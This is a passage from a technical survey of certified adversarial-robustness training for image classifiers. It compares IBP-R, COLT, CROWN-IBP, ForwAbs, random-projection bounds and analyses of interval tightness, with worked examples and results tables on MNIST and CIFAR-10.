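where x′ is an adversarial example and f(x′) the network's scores for it, ρ and λ set the strength of the two penalties, and the last term is L1 weight decay. The attack searches a box at least 1.6 times as wide as the one that the verifier will later check. IBP supplies the bounds for the areas. During the warm-up, the radius grows from zero while the loss shifts gradually from ordinary training to this objective.

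Like the RS loss, the area depends on the product lu, but its gradient does not fade for very unstable neurons. Minimizing the area pushes the lower bound up with a strength proportional to u and the upper bound down with a strength proportional to −l, so the push on each bound is three times as strong for [−3, 3] as for [−1, 1].

Balunović and Vechev had already used the same product in COLT, a method that trains the network in stages, starting from the input. At each stage, COLT freezes the earlier layers, encloses their possible outputs in a zonotope and attacks the remaining layers from inside it. Each stage needs its own penalty weight and radius, whereas IBP-R trains all layers at once with a single penalty weight. De Palma and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10, using the same architecture for both at each radius. They averaged three runs and verified the networks with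 branch and bound for up to 30 minutes per image.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLT, ε = 2/255 | 78.37% | 65.66% | 61.88% | 30,500 s |
| IBP-R, ε = 2/255 | 78.19% | 66.39% | 61.97% | 9,340 s |
| COLT, ε = 8/255 | 51.94% | 31.68% | 28.73% | 10,300 s |
| IBP-R, ε = 8/255 | 51.43% | 31.89% | 27.87% | 5,920 s |

IBP-R nearly matches COLT in much less time. Its certified accuracy at ε = 2/255 is 16 points higher than that of Xiao and colleagues' network. The stronger verifier cannot explain the whole difference, because their network misclassified half of the test images under PGD attack. The wider attacks, the different architecture and the new penalty may all have contributed.

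How IBP-R compares with IBP training depends on the radius. At ε = 2/255, Shi and colleagues' networks had 66.84% clean accuracy and 52.85% certified accuracy, both well below IBP-R's. At ε = 8/255, their certified accuracy was 34.42%, well above IBP-R's, and their clean accuracy was 48.28%. De Palma and colleagues point out that those networks had about eight times as many parameters, and they expect IBP-R to do better at a similar size.

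They also tried switching off the area penalty for any training image on which the attack succeeded, since tight bounds cannot help to prove robustness where it does not hold. At ε = 8/255, this raised clean accuracy to 52.74% and lowered certified accuracy slightly, to 27.55%. At ε = 2/255, it did not help.

According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, the best current methods still train with both attacks and bounds, then use branch and bound for the final proof. Their classification loss uses a single coefficient to interpolate between the attack's estimate of the worst loss and the IBP bound.

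### Exact bounds at unstable neurons

A bound can be exact even when some neurons are unstable. In the small network at ε = 0.5, one hidden neuron is unstable, yet linear relaxation gives the exact lower bound on the first output and the exact upper bound on the second. *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Zhu, Ni and colleagues, 2020) therefore penalises the gap between the relaxation and what the network can actually compute.

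The linear function that bounds a lead from below, which Liu and colleagues used for their envelopes, is lowest at some corner of the box. The first penalty, d, compares this lowest value with the network's real lead at that corner:

d = lead at the corner − relaxed lower bound on the lead.

The true minimum of the lead lies between these two numbers, so d is at least as large as the relaxation's error. In the small network at ε = 0.5, the linear function 2x₁ − 2x₂ has its minimum of −0.4 at the corner (0.5, 0.7). The network's actual lead there is zero, so d = 0.4.

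The first penalty, d, can be small even when the hidden values in the relaxation differ greatly from those in the real network. The second penalty, r, therefore measures each unstable neuron separately. For each one, the relaxation uses either the upper line, which touches the ReLU's graph at z = l and z = u, or a lower line that touches it at z = 0. The penalty is the distance from the neuron's real input at the corner to the nearest contact point of the line used, averaged over all unstable neurons. If r is zero, the relaxed bound is exact. In the small network, the input is −0.2 and the relaxation uses the lower line, so r = 0.2.

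Zhu and colleagues added both penalties to Wong and Kolter's worst-case loss from linear relaxation. They also added r to the first stage of CROWN-IBP, which uses linear relaxation early in training and plain IBP at the end. Each cell in the table gives the result without the penalties, then with them.

| Training method, data set and network | Clean error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear relaxation, MNIST, ε = 0.1, small | 1.19% → 1.09% | 4.47% → 3.65% |
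| Linear relaxation, MNIST, ε = 0.3, small | 7.88% → 7.28% | 31.25% → 29.65% |
| Linear relaxation, CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255, small | 38.19% → 37.30% | 53.19% → 51.52% |
| Linear relaxation, CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255, large | 29.42% → 29.76% | 45.78% → 45.19% |
| Linear relaxation, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, large | 59.73% → 59.82% | 74.04% → 73.74% |
| CROWN-IBP, MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 1.88% → 1.76% | 7.01% → 6.64% |
| CROWN-IBP, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 54.02% → 53.78% | 66.94% → 66.64% |

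The verified error fell in every row and the clean error hardly changed, so the penalties did not trade accuracy for certificates as the RS loss did on CIFAR-10. But the gains are small, and Zhu and colleagues chose different penalty weights for different settings. They also trained ten small MNIST architectures with CROWN-IBP five times each. Adding r lowered the average verified error for nine of the ten, and the mean reduction across all ten was about a third of a point. Most improvements were smaller than the spread between runs.

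The penalties work best with accurate bounds. Training with linear relaxation often estimates the bounds from random projections to save memory. On the small MNIST network at ε = 0.1, the penalties cut the verified error by 18% in relative terms with exact bounds, but by only 3% with estimated ones.

On a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the penalties reduced the verified error about as much as a verifier that needs much more computation. The error fell by 10% in relative terms at ε = 0.1 and 9% at ε = 0.3. Salman and colleagues had achieved reductions of 6% and 10% by solving linear programs for every neuron, using 10,000 processor cores.

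### Exploding bounds and inactive neurons

IBP training has the opposite problem. It leaves few neurons unstable and switches most neurons off. In Shi and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 setup at ε = 8/255, 76% of the neurons were always off within the box, 21% were always on and 3% were unstable. Without batch normalisation, 91% were off and 7% were on.

Active neurons add error to IBP's bounds and inactive ones do not, because IBP does not track how an active neuron's output depends on its input. Linear relaxation is exact in both states, so it pushes training less toward either state. Shi and colleagues found about 19% of neurons active after CROWN-IBP training, even without a penalty to encourage activity.

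They addressed both this imbalance and the explosion of the bounds at the start of training. Their initialisation draws the weights of a layer with n inputs per neuron from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n. These weights double the expected width of the bounds and the ReLU halves it, so the average width stays constant across layers.

A penalty then limits how far the widths may grow during the warm-up:

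(1/(τm)) · Σ max(0, τ − Δ₀/Δᵢ).

Here Δ₀ is the width at the input, Δᵢ is the average width before the ReLU in hidden layer i, m is the number of hidden layers, and τ = 0.5. The penalty is zero when no layer's average width exceeds twice the input width. In the small network at ε = 0.1, the hidden widths are 0.4 and the input widths are 0.2, so the penalty is zero. Doubling the first-layer weights would raise the penalty to 0.5. The penalty is at most 1, whereas a sum of squared widths has no upper limit.

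The same cap weakens the penalty when the bounds are very wide, which is when the penalty is most needed. If a layer's bounds are a thousand times as wide as the input's, halving their width raises the ratio Δ₀/Δᵢ only from 0.001 to 0.002. This may be why the penalty works better when combined with the initialisation.

A second penalty balances active and inactive neurons. For each layer, α is the sum of the interval centres of the neurons that are always on, divided by the sum of the absolute centres of those that are always off. A similar ratio, β, compares how much the two groups contribute to the variance of the centres. The penalty is

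(1/(τm)) · Σ [max(0, τ − min(α, 1/α)) + max(0, τ − min(β, 1/β))],

which is zero when both ratios lie between 1/2 and 2 in every layer. Because the ratios weigh neurons by their distance from zero, a few strongly active neurons can balance many weakly inactive ones. The penalty can therefore be zero even when most neurons are off.

The weight of both penalties falls to zero as ε reaches its target, so training ends with the ordinary IBP loss. The table shows how much each part contributes on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 after 160 epochs, averaged over five runs.

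| Setup | Clean error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|
| IBP without batch normalisation | 57.08% | 69.43% |
| IBP with batch normalisation after every layer | 53.80% | 67.01% |
| The same, with the new initialisation | 54.59% | 67.63% |
| With initialisation and growth penalty | 53.08% | 66.74% |
| With initialisation and balance penalty | 53.29% | 66.46% |
| With both penalties, without initialisation | 52.45% | 66.34% |
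| With all parts | 51.72% | 65.58% |

The verified error fell by 3.9 points, of which batch normalisation accounts for 2.4. The initialisation and the penalties account for the rest and help most when used together. They added about 9% to the training time. After only 70 epochs, they reduced the verified error from 69.88% to 68.81%. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, also after 70 epochs, it fell from 12.03% to 11.03%. On TinyImageNet, it fell by half a point after 80 epochs.

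When Shi and colleagues added the initialisation and penalties to CROWN-IBP, the results did not change significantly. This fits the small gains that Zhu and colleagues saw with CROWN-IBP, and suggests that its tighter early bounds already provide much of the same benefit.

### Penalties that dead neurons can satisfy

*Improve Certified Training with Signal-to-Noise Ratio Loss to Decrease Neuron Variance* (2024) argues that certified training often over-regularises networks by pushing neurons into a stable state, which lowers certified robustness. It studies this problem by examining the variance and stability of neurons, and proposes losses inspired by the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the strength of a signal with the noise around it.

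One such comparison is the ratio |μ|/r, where μ is the centre of an interval and r is its radius. The ratio is greater than 1 exactly when the interval lies strictly on one side of zero. It is appealing because rescaling a layer without biases does not change it, and a wide interval can still have a high ratio if its centre is far enough from zero. The second hidden neuron of the small network has a ratio of 4 at ε = 0.1 and 0.8 at ε = 0.5. But a neuron with the interval [−5.1, −4.9] has a ratio of 50 even though it always outputs zero.

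The RS loss and the triangle's area depend on the interval's position as well as its width, but neither distinguishes a neuron that is always on from one that is always off. At ε = 0.5, the small network's second hidden neuron becomes always on if its bias rises by 0.2, and always off if its bias falls by 1.8. Both changes give the same RS loss, area, worst-corner loss and gap d from Zhu and colleagues. Only the loss on the unperturbed input is lower when the neuron stays on. Gradient descent would probably keep this neuron on, because that takes the smaller change in bias, but would turn off a neuron with an interval of [−1.8, 0.2].

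A penalty computed separately for each image is the same for a dead neuron as for a useful one that is off around that image but on around others. Zhu and colleagues' penalties carry less risk, since they no longer apply to an unstable neuron once the bound is exact. Without batch normalisation, training can satisfy Shi and colleagues' growth penalty merely by shrinking all the network's values.

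A penalty can close these loopholes by specifying where each interval should be. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* does this in the last hidden layer with the help of a teacher, a network of the same architecture that has had only adversarial training. If the teacher's neuron outputs t on the original image, one version of the penalty on the new network's interval [l, u] is

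max((l − t)², (u − t)²) = (|μ − t| + r)².

This penalty grows with the interval's radius, as a width penalty does, and also with the distance of the interval's centre from t. A dead neuron has a radius of zero but still incurs a penalty of t², so switching a neuron off avoids the penalty only on images where the teacher's neuron is off too.

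## Cheap estimates of bound width

A penalty on certified bounds needs new bounds at every training step, so computing time limits which penalties are practical. IBP takes about as long as two forward passes through the network. Full linear relaxation takes far longer because it must find an interval for each hidden neuron before it can set that neuron's bounding lines. CROWN finds the interval by treating the neuron as an output and substituting lines backwards from it to the input, so every hidden neuron needs its own backward pass. For L layers of n neurons each, Zhang and colleagues estimate that this takes about Ln times as much computation as a forward pass, or 5,000 times as much for five layers of 1,000 neurons.

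In *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021) timed IBP and CROWN on an ordinary MNIST classifier. IBP took 0.006 seconds per image and CROWN took 0.25 seconds. Bounding the 60,000 MNIST training images once, one at a time, would therefore take 6 minutes with IBP and over four hours with CROWN. Memory is also a limit, since CROWN needed more than 12 GB to verify a single CIFAR-10 image on a small four-layer network.

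### Linear bounds for the outputs only

Zhang and colleagues' CROWN-IBP uses linear relaxation only to bound the score differences between the correct class and the others, which the loss is computed from. IBP first bounds all the hidden neurons in a forward pass. These intervals determine the lines that bound each unstable ReLU, and a single backward pass then bounds the score differences. The backward pass carries one row of coefficients per class, so with ten classes it takes about as much computation as ten forward passes, regardless of the number of hidden neurons. The bounds are looser than CROWN's because the lines are computed from IBP's wider intervals.

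The training loss has the same form as in IBP training, but its certified margins are a weighted average of two bounds:

m = (1 − β) · m_IBP + β · m_CROWN-IBP.

A weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound. In the small network at ε = 0.5, IBP with merging gives a margin of 0 and linear relaxation gives −0.4, so a weight of β = 1/2 on the linear bound gives −0.2. Taking the larger value would give a tighter bound, but averaging lets training move gradually from one bound to the other. Zhang and colleagues lower β from 1 to 0 while ε grows, so the linear bound stabilizes early training, when IBP's intervals grow very large, and training ends with IBP alone.

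They drop the linear bound at the end of training because it seems to restrict the network too much at large radii. When they trained a small MNIST network on linear relaxation alone, the norm of a convolutional layer's weights stopped growing, then began to shrink at around ε = 0.2, and the verified error rose. With CROWN-IBP, the norm kept growing. They kept the linear bound throughout training (β = 1) only for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where they also used it for the final check.

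The table compares the two methods on the same large network, with κ falling from 1 to 0 in both cases.

| Data set | Clean error, IBP | Clean error, CROWN-IBP | Verified error, IBP | Verified error, CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 2.74% | 2.17% | 8.73% | 7.03% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.4 | 2.74% | 2.17% | 14.80% | 12.06% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 39.22% | 28.91% | 55.19% | 46.43% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 58.43% | 55.27% | 70.81% | 67.76% |

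Both errors fell in every row, most at ε = 2/255, where the linear bound stayed in use to the end. CROWN-IBP was also less sensitive than IBP to the training schedule. Across a range of smaller architectures, it reached lower verified errors than IBP for every length of the ε ramp. IBP without a clean loss term sometimes failed to converge when the ramp was short.

### Bounding the loss directly

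Carrying one row per class through the backward pass adds little overhead for CIFAR-10 but a lot for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In 2020, Xu and colleagues removed this overhead with a technique they called loss fusion. It treats the loss as the last layer of the network and bounds that single number, so the backward pass carries only one row.

The worst-case loss is ln(1 + Σ exp(−mⱼ)). Because the logarithm is increasing, an upper bound on the sum gives an upper bound on the loss. Each exponential is convex, so the straight line joining its endpoints over the interval of possible mⱼ values lies above it, like the upper line for a ReLU. Adding these lines gives one linear function of the scores, which CROWN-IBP can propagate backwards in the usual way.

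According to Lyu and colleagues, the saving made it possible to train large networks with CROWN-IBP on TinyImageNet and a downscaled version of ImageNet. But larger networks did not clearly improve certificates on CIFAR-10. At ε = 8/255, four larger architectures that Xu and colleagues trained with CROWN-IBP had verified errors between 66.62% and 68.25%, compared with 66.94% for Zhang and colleagues' best network.

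### Linear bounds in a forward sweep

Lyu and colleagues shortened the backward passes instead of limiting them to the outputs. By the time CROWN reaches layer k, it has already bounded every neuron in the earlier layers between two linear functions of the input. A backward pass from layer k can therefore stop after a few layers and substitute those functions for the neurons it has reached.

In the extreme case, the backward pass stops after one layer. The method, which Lyu and colleagues call linear bound propagation (LBP), then carries two linear functions per neuron forward through the network, much as zonotope propagation carries generators. Its computation grows linearly with the number of layers, while CROWN's grows quadratically. However, it stores one coefficient per input for each neuron in a layer, so it needs far more memory than IBP. On the MNIST classifier, LBP took 0.027 seconds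 per image, compared with 0.011 for CROWN-IBP. CROWN-LBP, which uses LBP for the hidden layers and a full backward pass for the outputs, took 0.032.

Lyu and colleagues also trace CROWN's poor results on IBP-trained networks to the lower line h = z. For an unstable neuron with interval [l, u], CROWN normally uses this line when u is larger than −l and h = 0 otherwise, which keeps the area between the upper and lower lines small. They prove that if the lower line is always h = 0, then LBP and CROWN-IBP are never looser than IBP, CROWN-LBP is never looser than LBP or CROWN-IBP, and CROWN is never looser than CROWN-LBP. In the small network at ε = 0.5, using h = 0 raises the certified margin from −0.4 to 0, the true minimum.

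The choice of line matters a great deal on an IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255:

| Verified error | IBP | CROWN-IBP | LBP | CROWN-LBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN's usual lines | 70.10% | 85.66% | 100% | 99.99% |
| Flat lower line | 70.10% | 70.01% | 70.05% | 69.98% |

With the flat line, linear relaxation beats IBP by only about a tenth of a point. Most neurons in this network are always inactive, and all four methods bound inactive neurons the same way. In an ordinary network, more than 95% of neurons are unstable, so linear relaxation has much more room to improve the bounds, and CROWN's usual lines tend to give tighter bounds than the flat line.

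Since dead neurons seemed to limit the network, Lyu and colleagues also replaced the ReLU. Their activation function, ParamRamp, rises like a ReLU but levels off at a height learned for each neuron. A neuron can then ignore small input changes while outputting a nonzero value. With IBP training on MNIST at ε = 0.4, ParamRamp lowered the verified error from 14.80% to 10.90%. With CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, it lowered the verified error from 66.94% to 65.19% and the clean error from 54.02% to 51.94%. These gains are far larger than those from checking the same network with tighter bounds. Part of the gain may come from the slight slope that some versions keep below zero, since a ReLU with such a slope also improved IBP training on CIFAR-10.

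### A width penalty from one forward pass

Even IBP's two forward passes add noticeably to the cost of training when the rest of the method is fast. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, halved the cost by ignoring the ReLUs. A ReLU never widens an interval, so treating every neuron as always on gives an upper limit on the IBP widths:

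δ₁ = 2ε|W₁|**1**, and δₖ = |Wₖ| δₖ₋₁ for each later layer,

where **1** is a vector of ones. The training loss, which they call ForwAbs, adds the sum of the output widths to the loss on an adversarial example x′:

L = ℓ(f(x′), y) + λ · (sum of the entries of δ at the last layer).

Computing the penalty takes one forward pass through a copy of the network that uses the absolute values of the weights and has no ReLUs or biases. In the small network at ε = 0.1, this pass gives hidden widths of 0.4 and output widths of 0.8, the same as IBP, because both neurons are on. The penalty is λ × 1.6. At ε = 0.5, the pass gives output widths of 4.0, slightly above IBP's 3.8.

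The formula doesn't depend on the image, so the penalty is the same for every training example. The penalty is proportional to ε, so doubling the radius in it has the same effect as doubling λ. It equals 2ε times a sum over all paths from an input to an output, where each term is the product of the absolute weights along the path. The small network has eight such paths, each with a product of 1, so its penalty is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6.

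Because ForwAbs ignores the ReLUs, biases do not enter its formula. Training therefore cannot lower the penalty by shifting a bias until a neuron switches off, as it can with a penalty on IBP widths. De Palma and colleagues found that strong L1 weight decay did not reduce the IBP loss nearly as much as ForwAbs did.

### Catastrophic overfitting

De Palma and colleagues developed the penalty to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training, not to obtain certificates. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a quicker attack than PGD, takes a single step of size ε in every coordinate. Training on FGSM examples can suddenly fail, leaving a network that still withstands FGSM but has almost zero accuracy under PGD. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting and associate it with a loss that curves sharply inside the box, where a single straight step is a poor way to find the worst point.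 A penalty on interval width might help by limiting how much the scores can vary inside the box.

On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer residual network trained with FGSM collapsed about halfway through 30 epochs at ε = 8/255, and within three epochs at ε = 24/255. ForwAbs prevented both collapses. The next table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for a seven-layer network after 160 epochs, averaged over five runs. N-FGSM, a version of FGSM that adds random noise before the step, already prevents the collapse at small radii.

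| Training method | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 16/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 24/255 | CIFAR-100, ε = 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% | 0.02% |
| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 37.92% | 17.61% | 14.39% | 4.31% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% | 5.52% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% | 6.15% |
| IBP training | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% | 3.78% |

At ε = 8/255, where N-FGSM did not collapse, the ForwAbs penalty made almost no difference. At ε = 24/255 on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from near zero to above that of five-step PGD. On CIFAR-100, it prevented the collapse, but accuracy remained below that of both versions of PGD. ELLE, a regulariser that encourages the loss to be nearly linear, also did better than ForwAbs on CIFAR-100 with the residual network at every radius tested.

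The penalty has to be strong to work at large radii, but a strong penalty reduces robustness at smaller ones. De Palma and colleagues chose λ for the residual network at ε = 24/255 and reused it at smaller radii, which greatly reduced robustness at ε = 12/255. Tuning for robustness alone also lowered clean accuracy considerably.

IBP certified at most 0.46% of the test images for the ForwAbs networks in the table. So the penalty narrowed the intervals enough to prevent catastrophic overfitting in single-step training, but not enough for IBP to certify more than a small fraction of images. By contrast, networks trained with plain IBP had certified accuracies within 0.5 points of their AutoAttack accuracies.

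### Random projections

All the bounds above are sound, and ForwAbs is a sound upper limit on width. Estimating the width from random samples is faster but loses that guarantee.

If linear relaxation bounds a neuron by a linear function ν·x + b, that function has a width of 2ε‖ν‖₁ over the box. This width is easy to compute once ν is known, but computing ν for every neuron in a layer takes a matrix with one row per neuron and one column per input. Linear relaxation also needs similar coefficients for every unstable neuron in the earlier layers, because each one adds approximation error. The total computation and memory therefore grow with the square of the number of hidden neurons.

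Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, avoid building these matrices. Replacing the ReLUs with lines makes the network linear, so passing a vector C through it gives ν·C for every neuron in the layer at once, without computing any ν. If the entries of C are suitable random numbers, a few of these products are enough to estimate ‖ν‖₁.

The suitable numbers come from the standard Cauchy distribution, whose density is 1/(π(1 + c²)). It is bell-shaped like the normal distribution but produces far more extreme values. A weighted sum of independent Cauchy variables is again Cauchy, and its scale is the sum of the absolute weights. This follows from the characteristic function, the average of exp(itC), which is exp(−|t|) for a standard Cauchy variable. Independent terms multiply, so for the weighted sum it is

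exp(−|ν₁t|) × … × exp(−|νₙt|) = exp(−‖ν‖₁|t|),

which belongs to a Cauchy variable with scale ‖ν‖₁. Normal random numbers would yield the Euclidean length of ν instead.

The scale s of a Cauchy variable is the median of its absolute value, because the variable lies between −s and s with probability (2/π) arctan(1) = 1/2. The mean absolute value can't be used to find s because it is infinite.

For ν = (3, −1, 2), the target is 3 + 1 + 2 = 6. Here is how five draws might turn out:

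| Random vector C | ν·C | Absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −2, 1) | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| (−1, 1, 0.2) | −3.6 | 3.6 |
| (0.3, 4, −0.8) | −4.7 | 4.7 |
| (2, −1, 3) | 13 | 13 |
| (−0.4, 0.7, −3) | −7.9 | 7.9 |

The median is 5.5. At ε = 0.1, the estimated width is 1.1 and the true width is 1.2, so the estimated interval is too narrow.

The typical error for a large number of samples r follows from a standard result. The median of r samples has a standard deviation of about 1/(2f√r), where f is the density at the true median. The absolute value of a Cauchy variable with scale s has density 2/(πs(1 + 1)) = 1/(πs) at s. The standard deviation is therefore πs/(2√r), and the relative error is

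π/(2√r) ≈ 1.57/√r.

The error is 22% at r = 50, which Wong and colleagues used in most of their experiments, and about 50% at r = 10. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. Roughly half the estimates fall below the true value.

The approximation errors of unstable neurons involve sums of only the positive coefficients. The positive part of a number a is (|a| + a)/2, so each of these sums is half the sum of the absolute values plus half the plain sum. The same estimator approximates the first, and one extra vector gives the second. With r fixed, the computation grows in proportion to the size of the network.

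### Speed and accuracy with random projections

In a test on one convolutional layer, the exact method ran out of memory at around 50,000 hidden neurons, while the estimate handled 4.2 million in 0.96 seconds. On MNIST, using ten projections cut training time to less than a minute per epoch and memory to under 700 MB, for a network that had previously taken hours and several gigabytes to train.

Wong and colleagues compared training with exact and estimated bounds on a small MNIST network at ε = 0.1. Exact bounds gave a clean error of 1.26% and a verified error of 4.48%. Bounds estimated with 50 projections gave 1.37% and 4.99%. The slightly higher error was worth accepting because the estimates took less computation, which allowed larger networks. A larger MNIST network reached a verified error of 3.67%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, a residual network with more than 100,000 hidden neurons reached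 a verified error of 46.11%, compared with a previous best of 80%.

A faster method, CROWN-IBP, soon followed. Zhang and colleagues found that, on a small MNIST network, training with 50 projections was 8 times slower than CROWN-IBP and used 4 times as much memory. CROWN-IBP also keeps its bounds sound.

All these verified errors come from exact linear-relaxation bounds, which Wong and colleagues compute after training. Computing them takes less memory than training because it does not require storing gradients. For networks too large for this exact check, they describe a bound that holds with a chosen probability. It replaces the median with a geometric mean, repeats the estimate, and multiplies the largest value by a safety factor. Certifying one image on a small MNIST network involves 6,572 estimates. For all of them to hold with 99% probability, the method takes the largest of ten geometric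 means over 200 projections for each estimate and increases it by 28%.

### Bounds that hold on average

Alsubaihi, Bibi and colleagues (2019), in *Expected Tight Bounds for Robust Deep Neural Network Training*, replace each ReLU with something simpler than a pair of lines. For a block made of a linear layer, a ReLU and another linear layer, they compute the upper bound of every hidden neuron. If it is negative, the neuron is always off and they remove it. Otherwise they treat the neuron as always on. The block becomes a single linear layer, and its interval has a width of

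2ε‖a M A‖₁,

where A is the first weight matrix, a is the row of second-layer weights for one output, and M is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron kept and a 0 for each one removed. This keeps the cancellation between layers that IBP loses. Deeper networks repeat the step block by block.

The method's interval for a block is exact if all neurons are stable, but an unstable neuron can make it wrong. For example, a block might have one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons that receive x and −x, and an output that adds them. The output is |x|, so its true range is [0, 1], while IBP gives [0, 2]. Each neuron can be on, so the method keeps both, computes x − x = 0, and returns [0, 0].

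Alsubaihi and colleagues analyze how their bounds behave on average over random networks. They assume that the weights are independent normal variables with mean zero, that the input has many coordinates, and that the average true range lies within some number of standard deviations of the average output. Under these assumptions, the average lower bound lies below the average true minimum, and the average upper bound lies above the average true maximum. A particular network can still violate the bounds, and Alsubaihi and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds can be much looser than IBP's when the weights are not normally distributed.

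The paper compares its intervals for a small trained MNIST network with exact ranges from a mixed-integer program, using 100 images. At ε = 0.01 and 0.02, the intervals contained the whole true range for every image. At ε = 0.03, they contained 97% of the true range on average and only 63.5% in the worst case. The paper still describes the intervals as a superset of the true bounds on real networks. The failures matter because the paper trains on MNIST with much larger radii, from 0.1 to 0.4. IBP's intervals were 15 to 17 times as wide as the paper's.

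Training with these bounds instead of IBP's worked without gradually raising ε or changing the loss weights. On MNIST, the large architecture trained successfully at all four radii, whereas with IBP it did so only at ε = 0.1. The networks also withstood PGD better than ordinarily trained ones, with similar clean accuracy. But Alsubaihi and colleagues measured robustness only with PGD, so the experiments do not show how many predictions a verifier could have certified.

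### Training on intervals that may be too narrow

Training can use an unsound estimate without risking false certificates if a sound method checks the finished network. However, the estimate can still steer training towards a network that fails the check.

How serious this is depends on the kind of error. A random projection's error changes with every draw, so the network cannot adapt to it, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel over many training steps. Each step is still noisy. In the example with ν = (3, −1, 2), the exact gradient of ‖ν‖₁ is (1, −1, 1), while the gradient of the median is the random vector that produced it, (0.5, −2, 1).

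Expected tight bounds always make the same error for the same weights, and gradient descent can exploit that error. If the block that computes |x| multiplied its output by 100, the true width would rise from 1 to 100, but the estimated width would stay at zero. A width penalty would not prevent this, and could even push the network towards weights that cancel in the estimate but not in reality.

Estimation errors in hidden layers can also make the bounding method misclassify neurons. In the small network at ε = 0.5, the second hidden neuron has a centre of 0.8 and a radius of 1.0, so it is unstable. An estimate that is 22% too low gives a radius of 0.78 and an interval of [0.02, 1.58]. The method then treats the neuron as always on and leaves out its approximation error in every later layer.

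Successful methods carry this kind of risk by design. SABR, for example, trains on intervals that may not hold outside the smaller box it propagates. Such training does not need a sound bound at every step, but it must produce a network that the final verifier can handle within its time limit.

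## Why narrow intervals cost clean accuracy

IBP training can make even very loose intervals narrow enough to certify predictions, but it usually lowers the network's clean accuracy. On a four-layer CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* reports clean accuracy of 81.2% after PGD training and 63.0% after IBP training. The paper attributes the loss to high tightness, where tightness is the width of the exact interval divided by the width of the IBP interval. Tightness is very low in an untrained network, but IBP training can raise it almost to 1. The paper argues that weights with such high tightness leave the network little freedom to fit the data.

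### Tightness before training

The proofs concern deep linear networks, which have several weight matrices and no ReLUs. Such a network computes a single linear function, but IBP still bounds it layer by layer and so still loses the cancellations between layers. Suppose that there are two layers with n neurons between them, and that the weights are independent normal variables with mean zero. The expected exact width divided by the expected IBP width is then

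τ(n) = √π · Γ((n + 1)/2) / (n · Γ(n/2)) ≈ √(π/(2n)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.

Each input reaches each output along n paths, one through each hidden neuron. The path weights have random signs and largely cancel, so the size of their sum grows like √n. IBP adds their absolute values, whose sum grows like n, so tightness falls like 1/√n. With 500 hidden neurons the tightness is 0.056, so IBP's intervals are about 18 times too wide.

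Depth makes the bounds much looser. For a network with L layers whose narrowest hidden layer has n neurons, the expected tightness at initialisation is at most τ(n)^⌊L/2⌋. A seven-layer network with at least 500 neurons in each hidden layer therefore starts with an expected tightness below 0.0002. The initialisation of Shi and colleagues keeps the average width of the bounds constant from layer to layer, but it does not change the tightness, because the scale of the random weights cancels out of the ratio.

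ReLUs change the result by a constant factor. About half the neurons in a random network are off, so a two-layer ReLU network with n hidden neurons behaves like a linear one with n/2. When n is large, its tightness is √2 ≈ 1.414 times that of a linear network of the same width. Simulations on MNIST gave a factor of 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one. In deeper convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, tightness fell polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, as predicted.

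### What exact bounds require of the weights

IBP is exact for a two-layer linear network if and only if no two paths from the same input to the same output have weights of opposite sign. The small network doesn't meet this condition because its second input reaches the first output along paths of weight 1 and −1, which cancel in the function but not in IBP's sum.

The condition also limits which functions the network can compute. Suppose there are two inputs and two outputs, and all the weights involved are nonzero. Each hidden neuron lies on four paths, one for each input-output pair. The product of the four path weights contains each of the neuron's weights twice, so it is positive, and an even number of the four must be negative. If no paths cancel, each entry of the combined matrix W₂W₁ has the same sign as its paths, so an even number of its four entries must also be negative. The network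 therefore cannot compute both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, because only one of their four coefficients is negative.

With d inputs and d outputs, the signs in one row and one column determine all the others, so only 2d − 1 of the d² signs are free, or 19 out of 100 for d = 10. Any two outputs must therefore move in the same direction as each other in response to every input, or in opposite directions in response to every input. In a linear classifier with three classes, at least two classes would have scores that rise and fall with exactly the same pixels. Additional layers impose further conditions.

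Zero weights can prevent cancellation. If the first layer copies the inputs and the second computes the outputs, each input reaches each output by only one path. But this takes a hidden layer at least as wide as the input. The paper's example is data that has d coordinates but lies in a random k-dimensional subspace. A linear network can compress each point to k numbers and reconstruct it exactly, but the box around the point grows in the process. When d is much larger than k = 100, IBP multiplies the radius by about 64, and even the smallest box that contains the true outputs is about 8 times as wide as the original. A hidden layer of width d could pass the data through without any growth.

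ReLU networks have more freedom than this because the sign condition applies only to the neurons that are on at a given input, so the signs can differ from one image to another. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) cites a proof that networks certified by IBP can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. The drop in clean accuracy therefore comes from limits on what a network of finite size can represent and what training can find.

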